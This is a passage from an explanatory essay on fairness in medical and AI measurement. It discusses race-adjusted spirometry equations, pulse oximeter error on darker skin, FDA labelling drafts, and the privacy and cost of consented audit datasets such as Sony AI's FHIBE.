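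A correction of this size can decide a diagnosis. Suppose a man blows out 2.9 litres in one second, which is 73% of the expected 4.0 litres. If the software lowers the expected figure by 12%, to 3.5 litres, his result rises to 82%. A clinic that treats anything below 80% as impaired would diagnose him only if the correction were not applied.

Healthy Black people in these datasets blow out less air on average than white people of the same standing height, in part because their trunks tend to be shorter relative to their legs. Supporters of race-specific equations argued, with good reason, that a single standard can therefore label healthy people as ill, which may keep someone from becoming a firefighter or having an operation for lung cancer. But the lower averages can also reflect polluted air, poverty and childhood illness. An equation that lowers the expected figure for a whole group treats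 the effects of those conditions as normal.

In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single race-neutral equation. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the switch could change whether about 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired lungs. It could also raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. The old and new equations predicted symptoms, use of health care and deaths about equally well, so the racial categories had added little medical information.

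This history is a strong argument against using race as the category, but a weaker one against correcting an oximeter. The spirometer had measured the litres of air correctly, and the race adjustment changed what counted as normal, for which there is no independent reference. An oximeter's error is in the measurement itself, and its size can be checked against a blood sample. A company can therefore test whether its correction brings the readings closer to the blood values in each group, and drop it if it doesn't.

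### Changing the sensor

A better sensor, such as the laser oximeter that Pologe and colleagues tested, can remove the cause of an error for everyone, so nobody has to ask or guess which group a user belongs to. Medtronic instead changed the signal processing in its new Nellcor system, which it presents as more consistent across skin tones. A second viewpoint or a higher resolution can help cameras with hidden joints and small figures, whatever the person's age or weight.

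New hardware is slow and expensive to introduce, however. The FDA generally requires a new application, with new clinical tests, when a company significantly changes an oximeter's optics or its oxygen calculation. Hospitals may keep their old monitors for years, and people who buy the cheapest fingertip devices will probably get the improvement last. A redesign can also introduce new faults, so the company still has to test the device on a wide range of people.

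### Saying where a system is untested

Disclosure is the quickest remedy. A developer could state today that nobody has tested its pose estimator on wheelchair users or on people with a BMI above 35, and a clinic could then choose another product or run its own test. For prescription oximeters, the FDA draft recommends that the labelling give the mean error and its confidence interval for each Monk band. A hospital could use these figures to compare devices before buying.

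Home users would get less information. The recommended leaflet for oximeters sold without a prescription gives the overall accuracy and explains how the study covered different skin tones, but it need not list the error for each tone. In the FDA's sample text, a reading of 90% may mean a true saturation of 87% to 93%. For someone whose oximeter reads 2 points too high, the range is more like 85% to 91%, and they would not learn this from the leaflet.

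Advertising can make the figures even less clear. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) describes the new Philips sensor as accurate to 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", but that figure is an overall RMSE, not the error for each skin tone. Under the draft, a company that met the criteria could print on the box that its oximeter performs "comparably" across skin tones even if the measured gap at low saturations were nearly 3 points.

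The main objection to disclosure is that it leaves users to correct for the error themselves. A nurse who knows that an oximeter may read too high on dark skin doesn't know whether to subtract one point or four for the patient in front of her. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* reports that Roots, a party to a lawsuit over oximeters, said Medtronic had agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures about possible false readings on darker skin. A brochure may prompt a doctor to order a blood test sooner, but it doesn't help a patient at home who trusts a reassuring number.

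### The data an audit needs

Testing any of these remedies requires information about people's bodies that many would rather keep private. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the leader of Sony AI's FHIBE project describes a conflict between fairness, usefulness and privacy. The dataset had to be public and diverse to be useful, but each extra detail revealed more about the people in it.

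The team left out children because their privacy and rights raised too many difficulties, even though including them would have made the dataset more useful. It recorded pronouns instead of sex or gender identity, since people usually share their pronouns openly. It also collected height, weight and, optionally, disability and pregnancy status, but released only totals.

Those precautions were justified because FHIBE shows people's faces, so an acquaintance who recognised someone could look up whatever the labels revealed, even with names removed. Sorting the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and some groups have only one image. Contributors supplied about six images each, so nine images may show only one or two people. Adding height and disability would single out many more people.

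The precautions also rule out outside audits by height, weight or disability. The data's owner could run the audit instead. Developers would submit their software, and the owner would run it on the photographs and release only the error for each height or weight band. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face-recognition programs on images that it does not release. The owner would have to withhold results for very small groups, because an average for a group of one would disclose that person's data.

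European law gives special protection to data about health and ethnic origin, but the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process these data to detect and correct bias if they can't do so with other data. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend this permission to other AI systems.

To meet the obligations that come with consent, Xiang and colleagues let participants withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment. The team has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can, so two audits a year apart may use slightly different photographs. It also used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates, then checked every picture by hand.

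All this makes consented data expensive. The team bought 28,703 images at an average of $10.75 each, but only 10,318 reached the first release, so each usable image cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform brought the cost to about $74 per image. Twenty-five researchers, engineers and managers also worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. A dataset of 61,940 images that focused on objects instead of people cost $1.08 per image, not counting researchers' time.

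At $30 each, a million training images would cost $30 million before any of those other expenses. An audit needs far fewer images: six photographs each of 200 short and 200 tall adults would cost about $72,000 at the same price.
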